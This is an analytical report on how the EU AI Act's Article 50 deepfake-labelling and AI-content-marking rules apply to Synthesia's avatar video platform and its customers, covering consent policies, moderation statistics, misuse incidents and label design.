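# Synthesia and the EU AI Act's rules on labelling deepfakes and marking AI-generated video

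## What Synthesia does and what Article 50 requires

Synthesia is a London company that sells software for making videos without a camera. Its customers are mostly businesses, which use the videos for staff training, internal announcements, product explainers and marketing. The presenter in each video is an avatar, a realistic AI-generated figure that speaks the customer's script. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has set rules on how companies like Synthesia, and the businesses that use their tools, must disclose that such content is AI-generated.

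To make a video, a customer types or pastes a script into Synthesia's web editor and picks an avatar, a voice and a language. The software turns the text into speech and generates footage of the avatar speaking it, with lips and face timed to the sound. The customer adds slides or a background, renders the video, and downloads it or shares a link. To correct a mistake, the customer edits the text and renders again, without going back to a studio.

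Synthesia offers several kinds of avatar. Stock avatars are available to all customers and are typically made from footage of an actor. A custom avatar copies a particular person, such as a chief executive or a trainer, for one customer, and Synthesia requires the consent of the person being copied. A fully AI-generated avatar has a face that isn't copied from any particular person. All of these avatars can look equally real to a viewer.

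### Who is a provider and who is a deployer

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest requirements fall on systems it classes as high-risk, but Article 50 applies regardless of that classification. Article 50 is meant to keep people from mistaking AI output for the real thing or a machine for a person, and it splits the duties between two roles.

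The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of published answers, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Synthesia is a provider. It is based in London, but the duties also bind providers outside the EU.

A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. For a Synthesia video, that is usually the customer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define "authority" as responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, including the outputs. Deployers don't need technical control of the system, so a bank that knows nothing about how Synthesia's models work is still the deployer when it makes an avatar video for its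 branches.

The deployer is the organisation, not the employee who typed the script. The bank remains the deployer if a freelancer operates the tool on its behalf. If the bank commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, the bank is not a deployer, and the agency presumably is. A platform that only hosts the finished video is not a deployer either. Someone who makes an avatar video purely for friends has no duties under the deployer rules, although Synthesia's own duties still cover that video. Companies outside the EU count as deployers if they direct or authorise distribution in the EU, and the European Commission treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as doing so.

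One company can be both provider and deployer, as Synthesia would be if it made an advertisement for itself with its own avatars. A customer can also become a provider if it modifies an existing system, for example by training it on new data, and puts the result into service under its own name. Connecting Synthesia's unmodified tool to an existing workflow does not make the customer a provider.

### The duties in Article 50

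Article 50(1) requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people who interact directly with it learn they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission reads this as applying only to a two-way exchange, in which a person gives input and the system itself responds. An ordinary Synthesia video plays the same way for everyone and does not respond to viewers, so it falls outside the paragraph. An avatar that took viewers' questions and replied to them would fall inside it, and its provider would be unlikely to qualify for the obviousness exception. The Commission limits that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and gives realistic human-like avatars in virtual reality as an example that does not qualify.

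Article 50(2) matters most for Synthesia's own product. The provider of a system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output with a machine-readable signal that lets software recognise it as AI-generated. The provider must also make the means of detection available. The European Commission states explicitly that doing only one is not enough, so a watermark that nobody outside the company can read would not comply. The provider owes the duty to everyone likely to come across the content, and to the journalists, researchers, platforms and authorities who need to check it. The marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Robustness covers deliberate attacks as well as common alterations. If a video has sound, the provider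 must mark both the picture and the audio.

Article 50(2) requires AI-generated video to be marked whether or not it could fool anyone, so the rule covers a stock avatar, a digital copy of a chief executive and an invented face alike. It exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the customer's input, but the European Commission considers synthesising realistic speech in a specific person's voice to be well outside those exemptions.

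The Commission also describes an exemption for "business to business applications", but it almost certainly does not cover a general video tool like Synthesia, whose customers download files and publish them. To qualify, output must meet all three conditions: it must be strictly technical, it must be intended only for a limited, pre-defined group of professionals inside the provider's and deployer's organisations, and safeguards must keep it from leaving the company. A maintenance clip for one factory's technicians might come close to qualifying.

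Article 50(3) concerns emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which have no bearing on avatar videos. Under Article 50(4), a deployer that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose to viewers that AI generated or manipulated the content. Under Article 3(60), a deepfake is an image, a sound recording or a video that AI has made or altered. It must resemble "existing" people, objects, places, entities or events, and someone who sees or hears it would wrongly take it to be "authentic or truthful". A later section considers the harder question of how this definition applies to a business video with an avatar presenter.

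Viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without any tools, so the European Commission rules out relying on the provider's machine-readable marking. A Synthesia customer who publishes a deepfake therefore needs to add a visible label, even if the video carries Synthesia's watermark. If the work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose the deepfake but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

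Article 50(4) also contains a separate rule for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. That rule does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exception covers only text, so a company cannot rely on it for avatar videos, even if it checks every one before release.

Article 50(5) requires all this information to be clear and distinguishable, to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure, and to meet any applicable accessibility rules. For a deepfake video, the European Commission envisages a disclosure at the start, with further ones later if viewers are likely to join partway through. First exposure is judged separately for each viewer, and a line in the terms of use is not enough. These requirements are hard to apply to machine-readable marking because people cannot perceive an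 invisible watermark when they first see a video. The Commission therefore treats the detection result as the information, and the moment a person checks the file as the first exposure.

### The Act, the Guidelines and the Code

The Commission published the Guidelines on 20 July 2026 to interpret the Act for the authorities, providers and deployers who have to apply it. Unlike the Act, the Guidelines are non-binding by their own terms, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Much of the detail above (the two-way exchange, the business-to-business conditions, the meaning of first exposure) rests on the Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

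The third document is the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI, appointed six independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Section 1 of the Code sets out marking and detection measures for providers, and Section 2 labelling measures for deployers. Signing is voluntary, and Synthesia has signed. On 8 July the Commission concluded that the Code adequately covers the obligations in Article 50(2), (4) and (5), and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that assessment the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

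If a company signs the Code, the European Commission and the national authorities will focus on whether it has carried out the Code's measures, and they may count those measures as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the benefit of signing for that section.

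Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three documents, notes, however, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still breach the Act.

The European Commission also maintains that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Formally that is right, since nobody has to sign, but the Code is much more specific than the Act. Under the Guidelines, a provider may use one marking technique or several, as long as the overall result meets the Act's requirements. According to Orrick, signatories to the Code commit to using at least two techniques for content that circulates online, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. A provider could therefore in principle satisfy the Act with less than signatories have promised to do.

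### Dates, fines and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a late amendment delayed one of its duties for some systems. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty in Article 50(2), but only for generative systems already on the market before 2 August. Synthesia had been selling its platform for years by then, so its existing system qualified for the extra time.

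The extension covered nothing else. For four months, until 2 December, a customer could have to show viewers a visible label on a deepfake that Synthesia did not yet have to mark.

Videos made before 2 August 2026 need neither marking nor a label, although the European Commission encourages companies to label old deepfakes where the effort is proportionate. On the Commission's reading, the date of generation counts for video, so an avatar video that a company rendered in July and first showed to staff in October escapes the labelling duty. If the company corrects the script in October and renders the video again, the new version is presumably new content and the duty can apply. The exemption will therefore cover fewer videos over time at companies that often update large libraries of training videos. The Commission is stricter about text on matters of public interest, which needs a label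 if it appears on or after 2 August, even if the AI wrote it earlier.

Providers and deployers that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover for the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €600,000. When setting a fine, the authorities should consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate or negligent, and how far the company cooperated.

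National market surveillance authorities, which each member state designates to police product rules, handle most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach. Under the amended Article 75 of the Act, the AI Office has exclusive competence where the same company or corporate group developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it (a model that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model). The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

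Synthesia's supervisor therefore depends on the models its product uses. National authorities are responsible if its avatar models are too specialised to count as general-purpose, or if any general-purpose model in the product comes from an unrelated company. Either way, national authorities supervise its business customers, unless those customers belong to the same corporate group as Synthesia.

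## Synthesia's argument that its consent rules anticipated the Act

Synthesia had rules about whose face and voice its customers could copy long before Article 50 applied, and it now presents those rules as an early version of what EU regulators later asked for. It made this argument most clearly in *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-generated content* (2026), published on 12 June 2026, two days after the European Commission published the Code. Alexandru Voica, the company's head of corporate affairs and policy, wrote that Synthesia had joined two initiatives early: the C2PA standard and a framework for responsible synthetic media from the non-profit Partnership on AI. He said both had shaped the company's thinking about disclosure, consent and provenance (the record of where a file came from), which he called "the same building blocks the Code of Practice now formalizes".

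The Code clearly includes disclosure and provenance, but it is doubtful that it includes consent, the principle Synthesia puts first.

### The consent rule and the screening of scripts

The consent rule covers voices as well as faces and, according to Synthesia's *AI Governance Practices*, applies to both the actors behind stock avatars and the people copied in custom ones. In a submission to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Synthesia described the requirement as "explicit recorded consent". The recording matters because the employee who operates the software is often not the person whose face it copies. At the time of the submission, Synthesia was still only planning to check its customers' identities. By April 2024, chief executive Victor Riparbelli was saying that users had to verify their identity as well as give consent, and that nobody could clone a person from a YouTube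 video (Fortune, 2024).

The consent rule covers cloning but not training. Synthesia also trains its models on what it calls "performances made public", and it does not claim that the people in them agreed.

Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, confirmed that customers may not create avatars of celebrities, public figures or dead people. He did not say whether a public figure's agreement would lift the ban. This gap matters because Synthesia sells avatars of chief executives, who may be public figures. Synthesia is stricter about dead people than some of its peers. D-ID, another AI video company, digitally recreated victims of domestic violence with their families' agreement, and Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) cites that project as a good example of how to seek consent.

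Consent determines who appears in a video but not what the avatar says, so Synthesia also checks every script before its models render the video (Voica, 2026, *Why we're partnering with Cinder*). Automated classifiers handle clear cases, and human reviewers handle appeals and ambiguous cases. Cinder, a moderation company, is now adding a software agent that rechecks all automated decisions and refers only those that need judgement to a person. Customers whose videos fail can edit the script and resubmit it. Until recently, they could lose the whole video, including earlier versions.

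Synthesia restricts stock avatars more tightly than custom ones. It told Ofcom that customers could not use stock avatars to promote tobacco or gambling, to share first-person experiences, or to talk about religion, race, politics, gender or sexuality, because the actors might not want to be associated with such content. Voica (2025), in *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report*, wrote that Synthesia allows political or news-like content only from enterprise customers who use custom avatars.

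Synthesia has released moderation figures for two years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked automatically | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Items removed automatically | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Items that reached human review | 792,586 | 441,086 or 382,792 (Voica gives both) |
| Items removed by reviewers | 138,692 | 70,272 |
| Appeals from users | over 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | about 31% |

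Automated removals rose from about 4.8% of the items checked to about 7.3%. More abuse, stricter filters or both could explain the rise. Reviewers reversed nearly a third of the decisions that users appealed in 2025, so the filters evidently block a fair amount of legitimate work too. When announcing the totals, Voica did not say how many removals involved attempts to clone someone without consent, and removals don't measure how many harmful videos got through.

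Two outside tests give some idea of that, although both results come from Synthesia's own accounts. In 2024 two experts from the firm Risky Business Solutions spent a month trying to make harmful videos. *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (Voica, 2024) reported that one slightly altered video of COVID-19 misinformation got past the safeguards because a human moderator mistakenly let it through after the automated system had flagged it. In 2026 the Belgian broadcaster RTBF tried several AI video tools for an investigation into scams. According to Voica, Synthesia blocked non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and crypto scams, while several competitors generated all of them.

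This record supports a good argument for Synthesia's approach. A platform that refuses to copy a face without permission can stop a deepfake from being made, whereas a label only warns viewers about a video that already exists, and a fraudster won't add one. A label also can't give the person depicted back control of their own face. In a March commentary for Fortune (2024), Voica called consent "the cornerstone of ethical conduct" and quoted a woman named Loiek, whose image someone had manipulated to voice statements she would never condone. She described it as a violation of her personal autonomy.

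### How early Synthesia acted

The Ofcom submission is undated, but Synthesia gave July 2022 as the date of its latest terms of service, so it probably wrote the document in the second half of that year. It claimed to have more than 10,000 corporate customers. By then, its stated policies already included recorded consent, screening before release, a ban on impersonation and the limits on stock avatars.

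Partnership on AI launched its framework in February 2023. Synthesia was one of ten launch partners, alongside Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok (Voica, 2024, *The Partnership on AI publishes Synthesia's case study*). Synthesia's own case study, published on 12 March 2024, is about preventing misuse. Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* summarises it as a combination of consent from the people depicted and moderation at the point of creation, including in grey areas such as misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency.

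All of this came before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission had already proposed requiring disclosure of deepfakes in its first draft of the Act, in April 2021. To show that it anticipated the draft too, Synthesia has to point to its founding. Synthesia (2026) traces its motto of "consent, control, and collaboration" to 2017, which is plausible but rests on the company's later recollection.

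### What Synthesia claims, and what it doesn't

"Anticipated the Act" could mean that Synthesia, like EU legislators, was worried about impersonation and acted early to prevent it. It could also mean that requiring consent serves the same purpose as Article 50, so a company with a strict consent rule already complies in substance.

Synthesia claims only to have acted early. In the same post that mentions building blocks, Voica called provenance the foundation of the company's Article 50 compliance, which suggests he did not think consent was enough. A week earlier, he had described consent as a way to protect people against impersonation and other image abuse, without mentioning viewers. When it signed the Code in July, Synthesia (2026) told customers that the rules divide responsibility between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Under its governance policy, paying customers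 can add visual or audio markers to their videos for the purposes of the AI Act, and are ultimately responsible for complying with the law.

The company's earlier comments on regulation were less warm. In an undated essay, Riparbelli, in *On Regulation of Synthetic Media*, argued that the right regulation would curb misuse and give companies a reason to safeguard powerful technology. But in August 2024 he was on a podcast, UKTN's *Why the UK must not make the EU's AI 'mistakes'* (2024), discussing what he saw as the EU's errors in regulating AI. In July 2025 he told the news site Sifted that Brexit might turn out to have saved the British economy because the UK would not be following "all these stupid regulations", a complaint aimed particularly at the AI Act, according to BeBeez's *Synthesia CEO says stupid EU regulations may vindicate Brexit* (2025). (Brexit did not spare Synthesia from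 Article 50.)

Someone can dislike the AI Act as a whole and still approve of its transparency rules, so Riparbelli's remarks don't contradict Voica's, but they make it harder to believe that Synthesia had long seen the Act as an extension of its own principles. In August 2024 Voica wrote that the company had advocated for legislation in the UK, Europe and beyond, but he was describing laws to protect people from non-consensual deepfakes, such as those used in sexually explicit videos and fraud. Neither man seems to have publicly linked consent to Article 50 before 2026.

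### Consent protects the person depicted, disclosure protects the viewer

When Synthesia stopped customers from cloning strangers in 2022, it was working on part of the problem that Article 50 addresses. The European Commission lists impersonation first among the risks that the article should reduce, followed by deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. It also mentions privacy and human dignity among the values at stake.

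But the two remedies cover different cases. Suppose a chief executive records her consent, approves the script and appears as an avatar in a message to staff. She has no grievance and the video meets Synthesia's rule, but her employees may still believe she sat in front of a camera. The Commission gives almost exactly this video as an example of a deepfake. Suppose instead that a company makes a deepfake of a politician who never agreed to it, and labels it clearly. The company has met its duty under Article 50(4), but Synthesia would have refused to make the avatar.

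The politician may still have a claim under other laws. The Commission points out that a deployer who makes a deepfake of an identifiable living person also needs a legal basis under data protection law, such as consent, and must respect any national rights over image and voice. Labelling an unlawful deepfake doesn't make it lawful. The part of Article 50 that comes closest to protecting the person depicted is its lighter labelling rule for artistic and satirical works, which the Act's recitals make subject to safeguards for other people's rights.

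Synthesia considers the customer the "controller" under data protection law, the party that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. The customer therefore carries most of the legal duty towards the person in the video. Recorded consent helps the customer meet that duty, but it does not affect whether viewers know the video is AI-generated.

Article 50 does not require consent, and the Commission says the Code adds nothing to the Act's obligations, so presumably neither section of the Code requires consent either. Voica's claim that the Code "formalizes" consent, among other things, therefore seems overstated.

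Partnership on AI's 2024 review of eleven case studies also treats disclosure and consent as separate themes, each with its own recommendations. It places Synthesia's case under a different heading, creative and malicious content, because the case is mostly about moderation. The voice-cloning company Respeecher and the dating app Bumble are under the same heading.

The review's advice on disclosure is much closer to Article 50 than anything in Synthesia's consent rule. It recommends that companies building AI tools put machine-readable signals in their output, and that creators label even artistic uses. For future versions of the framework, it suggests using more than one disclosure method because each has weaknesses. The Code now calls for signatories to use two marking techniques. Synthesia's support for this framework is therefore better evidence that it anticipated the law than its consent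 rule is.

Part of the confusion may come from the word "deepfake". In ISPR's *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me* (2024), a reporter's account of having an avatar made, Voica says the word has come to imply something unethical, such as sexual content made without consent, and calls synthetic media the "more benign, productive version". On that usage, consent is a strong reason not to call a video a deepfake, but the Act's definition doesn't mention consent.

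### Avatars that copy nobody

Consent rules help even less when an avatar isn't based on a real person. Synthesia now lets customers design a custom avatar with an AI-generated face, and it also offers AI-generated stock avatars. There is no one to ask for consent to these avatars, but the marking duty in Article 50(2) still applies to them.

The remaining danger to individuals is that a customer uses the image generator to produce the face of a real person who hasn't agreed. Voica acknowledged this in his April 2026 post on Synthesia 3.0. He wrote that AI-generated likenesses rely on other companies' image models and that Synthesia is "increasingly dependent" on checks inside those models to block non-consensual likenesses, alongside its own controls and testing. For these avatars, Synthesia has replaced a recorded agreement with a filter that it does not fully control. He presents this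 as a deliberate choice to build several layers of defence, which is reasonable, but a filter can only block a face it recognises, and it is presumably less likely to recognise a customer's former colleague than a film star.

Synthesia's content rules are stricter for stock avatars, to protect the actors. A custom avatar with an invented face falls under looser rules because the customer created the likeness. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the person depicted, but the same misleading script would harm viewers equally whichever avatar delivered it.

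### Actors who consented and still appeared in propaganda

The actors behind Synthesia's stock avatars had agreed to be copied, but their faces still appeared in political propaganda. Around 23 January 2023, videos appeared online of these avatars voicing support for Burkina Faso's military junta. Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup* (2023) suggested the videos could be a clumsy attempt at propaganda. Synthesia later confirmed that the videos broke its terms and banned the user, according to the AI Incident Database (2025), but their source remains unidentified.

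In a separate case, the research firm Graphika drew attention to avatars presenting a fictitious news programme called Wolf News. Riparbelli told the New York Times that Synthesia took full responsibility for the lapse and had banned the customers behind it, according to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*. Synthesia had four people watching for violations at the time, and Popular Science noted that propaganda is harder to flag than hate speech or explicit material.

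Some of the actors learned much later how their faces had been used. Futurism's *People will think I am involved in the coup*, citing Guardian reporting, describes models who were horrified to find themselves in clips made by groups linked to states such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mark Torres, a London creative director who had modelled for Synthesia, said he was in shock after first seeing one of the clips.

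Torres and the others had agreed to become avatars but had no say over each script, so they depended on Synthesia's moderation, which did not protect them. Synthesia had already told Ofcom that it screened all content before release and did not allow political content with stock avatars. It had the right rule but did not enforce it well enough. In August 2024 Voica wrote that, in response to Graphika's findings, the company had updated its policies to prevent political content with stock avatars and news-like content from non-enterprise accounts. Since the ban on political content already existed, the update presumably widened or tightened it. Voica also reported that 10% of staff now worked on trust and safety, a serious commitment compared with a team of four.

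Article 50 would have helped only through its requirement for machine-readable marking, which does not depend on the customer's honesty. A propagandist would have been very unlikely to add a visible label. If Synthesia had marked the files and the marking had survived, platforms and journalists could have identified the videos as AI-generated without recognising the avatars.

### Likeness rights and contracts

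The value of an actor's or employee's consent also depends on the contract that records it. In *AI human avatars*, a University of Reading report from September 2025, Pavis and Lees argue that British law leaves people poorly protected. The UK has no general right over one's own face or voice, so people have to rely on data protection law and, in very limited cases, on trade marks or the law against passing off. Performers have rights over recordings of their performances, but those rights do not cover digital imitations.

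Contracts fill the gap, and the stronger party usually writes them. Pavis and Lees describe buy-outs that permanently assign a worker's likeness, often as a condition of getting the job, and terms that make it hard to withdraw. They also cite the actor Gayanne Potter, who found that the train operator ScotRail was using an AI clone of her voice for announcements without her consent.

The report recommends a statutory right over image and voice, with a cheap route to court, and a ban on contracts that transfer a person's likeness without free, informed consent or fair pay. Under its proposal, nobody could sign the new right away completely or permanently. Pavis founded Replique, a consultancy on digital avatars that helped fund the research, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gaps in the law exist regardless. The report doesn't accuse Synthesia of unfair contracts. It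 mentions the company's customers only as examples of the benefits, such as a college in Bolton that cut its teachers' video recording time by 80%.

The argument still applies to Synthesia's custom avatars, because many are modelled on employees. A worker whose manager asks for a recording may not feel free to refuse, and may later wonder whether the avatar will keep presenting training videos after they leave the company.

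Synthesia began to address this on 16 April 2026, when it published an Avatar Governance Framework and a policy template for companies that make avatars of their staff, including senior executives. Sasa Markota, who leads on product and privacy in its legal team, wrote that there was a gap in the market for policies on how companies generate, use and retire these likenesses. Pavis and Lees similarly ask the British government for contract templates and model consent clauses, but they want them alongside a change in the law. Employees can't enforce a template in court if their employer chooses to ignore it.

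## When an avatar video needs a visible label, and who must add it

Under Article 50(4), a company must tell viewers that its presenter is artificial if the video is a deepfake, even if it has a fair contract with the person depicted. The European Commission splits the definition of a deepfake into four tests, and a video has to meet all of them.

### The four tests for a deepfake

To need a label, an avatar video must closely resemble its subject, though the likeness need not be perfect. The deployer judges this by how far the video reproduces the subject's distinctive features. A custom avatar easily meets this condition because the customer paid for a likeness. A stock avatar usually resembles the actor it is based on.

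The subject must also be "existing", a word the Commission reads more broadly than its ordinary meaning of "real". It includes anyone who could plausibly exist or have existed, because a convincing invention can deceive people too. It excludes things like dragons and people who fly unaided. On this reading, an avatar with an invented face can be a deepfake.

A court might prefer the narrower reading, but only Synthesia customers who use avatars with fully AI-generated faces would then have a good chance of avoiding the label requirement. A stock avatar made from footage of an actor resembles an existing person under either reading.

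The next test is that the subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. Avatars meet it because the Commission's list of what counts as a person includes "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas".

Finally, the video must falsely appear authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how it was made, including whether real people took part. Truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is factually correct. Because the definition joins the two with "or", a video with an accurate script about the fire exits can still meet this condition if viewers wrongly believe that a real person said it on camera.

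A company that never meant to fool anyone can still have made a deepfake, because the Commission treats false appearance as an objective matter. Whether a video counts as a deepfake depends on how realistic it is, what message it carries, where people will see it and what they expect, all taken together. Photorealism makes a deepfake more likely but isn't decisive. Film audiences expect special effects, but the Commission thinks fully AI-generated actors are still likely to mislead them.

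The deployer has to consider everyone who can reasonably be expected to watch, and the video may need a label even if it would mislead only the children or elderly people among them. The deployer doesn't have to plan for leaks, so a company that shows a video only in its corporate newsletter need not assume that the general public will see it.

Small edits, such as colour correction or a tidier background, generally don't create a deepfake. This helps a company that films a real trainer and cleans up the footage with AI, but not one that uses an avatar, because the avatar is the main thing on the screen. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects most disputes to be about whether content falsely appears authentic, since the Commission has made the "existing" test so easy to meet.

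### Three videos

The European Commission's examples of deepfakes include a video in which a realistic avatar of a company's CEO congratulates employees on their work and the year's results. The example closely matches Synthesia's business. It is a clear case because staff recognise the CEO and have every reason to think she recorded the message.

The example also shows that the deepfake rule covers internal videos. Unlike Article 50(4)'s separate rule on AI-generated text, it applies whether or not the content is published. The Commission does not regard messages on an internal corporate network as published, so a company can post an AI-written letter from its chief executive on the intranet without a label, but it must label a video of her avatar reading the letter aloud.

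A company might reply that its staff already know they are watching an avatar. If the chief executive has announced that an avatar delivers her Monday messages, and everyone who watches has heard this, it is hard to argue that the videos still falsely appear authentic. But the company would have to be confident that new joiners and people who missed the announcement also know. Telling every viewer beforehand more or less amounts to making the disclosure.

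A training video with a stock avatar calls for more judgement. Suppose an unfamiliar presenter explains how to file expenses. Employees may take her for a real person, which matters because the Commission treats the involvement of real people as part of authenticity. On the other hand, she isn't presented as anyone in particular, the expenses rules are correct, and staff who regularly watch such videos may well know that she is an avatar. The Commission accepts similar reasoning for audiobooks, where a cloned voice for a fictional character is not a deepfake if it deceives nobody about who is narrating.

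If the avatar is realistic, the case for a label still seems stronger than the case against one. A trainer is not a fictional character, and the Commission's main concern is whether viewers could be misled about authenticity, even if they wouldn't much mind. The Code also mentions employee training as a setting where companies use deepfakes. A company with a visibly stylised avatar, or with well-informed staff, could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need a label.

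For a public advertisement, the answer depends on what the avatar does. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include simulated consumers using a product in a teleshopping-style video, and a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product. Neither gets the lighter treatment for creative works. An avatar posing as a satisfied customer therefore needs an ordinary label. (Synthesia's rules already stop stock avatars from recounting first-person experiences, so this would have to be a custom one.)

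An avatar that only announces a sale is closer to the expenses trainer, but its audience is the general public, some of whom will be easier to mislead, so a careful advertiser would label it. The advertiser should also check the product shots, because an AI image that makes the product look better than it is can itself be a deepfake.

In advertising, more than one company may be responsible for the label. The law firm Lewis Silkin argues that an advertiser and its agency can both be deployers if, for instance, the advertiser sets the rules for using AI and approves the final version while the agency chooses the tools. The firm advises them to divide the work and the risk in their contract.

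### Synthesia's advice and its labels

Synthesia's advice to customers fits this reading of the law. On its help page, the company says that customers are normally the deployers and that they decide whether each video needs a label. It warns that the rule can cover a realistic presenter even if it isn't a real, identifiable person. Customers who are unsure about realistic video for EU audiences should assume a label is likely needed and ask their own lawyers.

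In July, Synthesia (2026) announced labels based on the EU's free "AI" icon, which customers can add to every scene. According to Synthesia's product note *Stay compliant with Content Credentials and AI labels*, users can choose a label in the editor, change its font and colour, and place it anywhere on the screen. They can also have the software label their videos automatically. If a company turns this on for its whole workspace, individual users can't turn it off. The visible label is off by default, unlike the provenance data that Synthesia adds to the file.

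Section 2 of the European Commission's Code describes a good label and is a useful guide even for deployers that haven't signed the Code. The main element must be the capital letters "AI", visible against any background and clear of other overlays, for example in the top right corner. The Code also encourages signatories to say whether AI generated or modified the content, because labels with an explicit word did better in user tests in several member states.

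Synthesia's ready-made label should meet the AI Act's labelling rules if the customer doesn't change it. But a customer who can choose any colour and position could make the label hard to read, for example by putting pale grey text on a white background.

The Code requires the label at the start of a video and, where possible, at regular intervals afterwards, with at least one after each interruption. Repeating the label helps inform people who join late or see only a clip or screenshot. The Commission makes the same point about late viewers in its Guidelines. A label in every scene meets this requirement, but one added only to the opening scene may not, especially in a long training video that people skip through.

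The rules are more flexible for closed internal use, such as training or informing employees. Signatories may put the notice outside the video, for instance on the page where staff open it, as long as people see it before they watch. An employer could therefore comply without using Synthesia's label.

In June, Synthesia welcomed the Code for recognising that businesses' informational videos circulate differently from content on consumer social platforms. For visible labels, the Code only changes where the notice goes in such videos. They still need one, and the concession doesn't cover a product explainer on a public website.

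### Whether the label should be on by default

Under a December 2025 draft of the Code, providers' labelling tools would in principle have been on by default, according to Pellicano's *AI transparency in the UK and EU*. The final Code only encourages providers to offer a label that users apply at their own discretion. Synthesia offers one, which is off by default. The business video company Vyond also leaves its label off by default and offers a single switch for the whole video, according to its *Disclosing AI-Generated Content with a Label*.

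There are good reasons to let customers decide. Whether a video is a deepfake depends partly on who will watch it and what they already know, which Synthesia can't tell from the script. Too many labels could also lead people to stop noticing them. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) and a group of private broadcasters raised this concern in June, when they wrote to the Commission that its draft Guidelines defined deepfakes too broadly. They feared having to label large amounts of content that deceives nobody.

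But customers will often leave an optional label off. The person making a training video may have a deadline and no legal training, and may never open the help page. Some will also worry that a label makes their videos look less professional, which is one of the frequent questions Synthesia lists. Missing labels could do more harm as labelling spreads because, as Lewis Silkin points out, people may start to assume that anything without a label is genuine. Figures on label use would help to show how often customers leave it off, but Synthesia gives none in its announcements.

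The point about knowing the audience justifies letting customers remove a label, but it only weakly supports leaving the label off by default. Synthesia could turn it on for all realistic avatars and still let customers switch it off. That would also match its advice to assume, when in doubt, that a label is needed. Some videos would be labelled unnecessarily, particularly those for audiences outside the EU, and some customers would probably be annoyed. The workspace setting achieves much the same thing at companies with a compliance team that knows about it, but small customers are less likely to have such a team.

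### Who answers for a missing label

On its help page, Synthesia summarises the EU and Californian fines and then states that "these obligations sit with the organisation deploying the content". That is true when a customer fails to label a deepfake, but not of Article 50 as a whole, because Synthesia would be liable for the fine if it failed to mark its output properly.

The remark is even odder for California, because Synthesia explains earlier on the same page that the state's law puts obligations on the provider and none on customers who generate videos. The two statements can't both be right, and a customer who read only the answer about fines would overestimate their own share of the risk.

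Synthesia is the deployer of its own avatar videos. It says it applies the same transparency standard to the AI content on its website, help centre and social channels, but it hasn't made that commitment through the Code. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, includes Synthesia among the 103 for Section 1, which covers providers, but not among the 219 for Section 2, which covers deployers. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed only Section 1, while Getty Images, Lenovo and the AI voice company Resemble.ai had signed both.

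Synthesia must label its own deepfakes whether or not it signs up to Section 2, but staying out is slightly awkward for a company that advises others on labelling.

### Avatars that hold a conversation

Synthesia also sells avatars that hold conversations, so the provider's duty under Article 50(1) to let people know they are dealing with AI is also relevant. Synthesia's *Introducing Roleplay Sessions* describes employees rehearsing sales calls and difficult feedback with an avatar that asks questions and pushes back. The company also advertises conversational surveys for customer insights and lead qualification, and offers real-time avatars that customers can build into their own software.

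Roleplays in which employees practise with an avatar may not need a notice. The European Commission accepts that AI is obvious when properly trained, AI-literate staff use an internal assistant they know to be AI, and these employees are in much the same position. For a sales prospect answering an avatar's questions on a company's website, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, although the avatar must also disclose that it is AI if asked.

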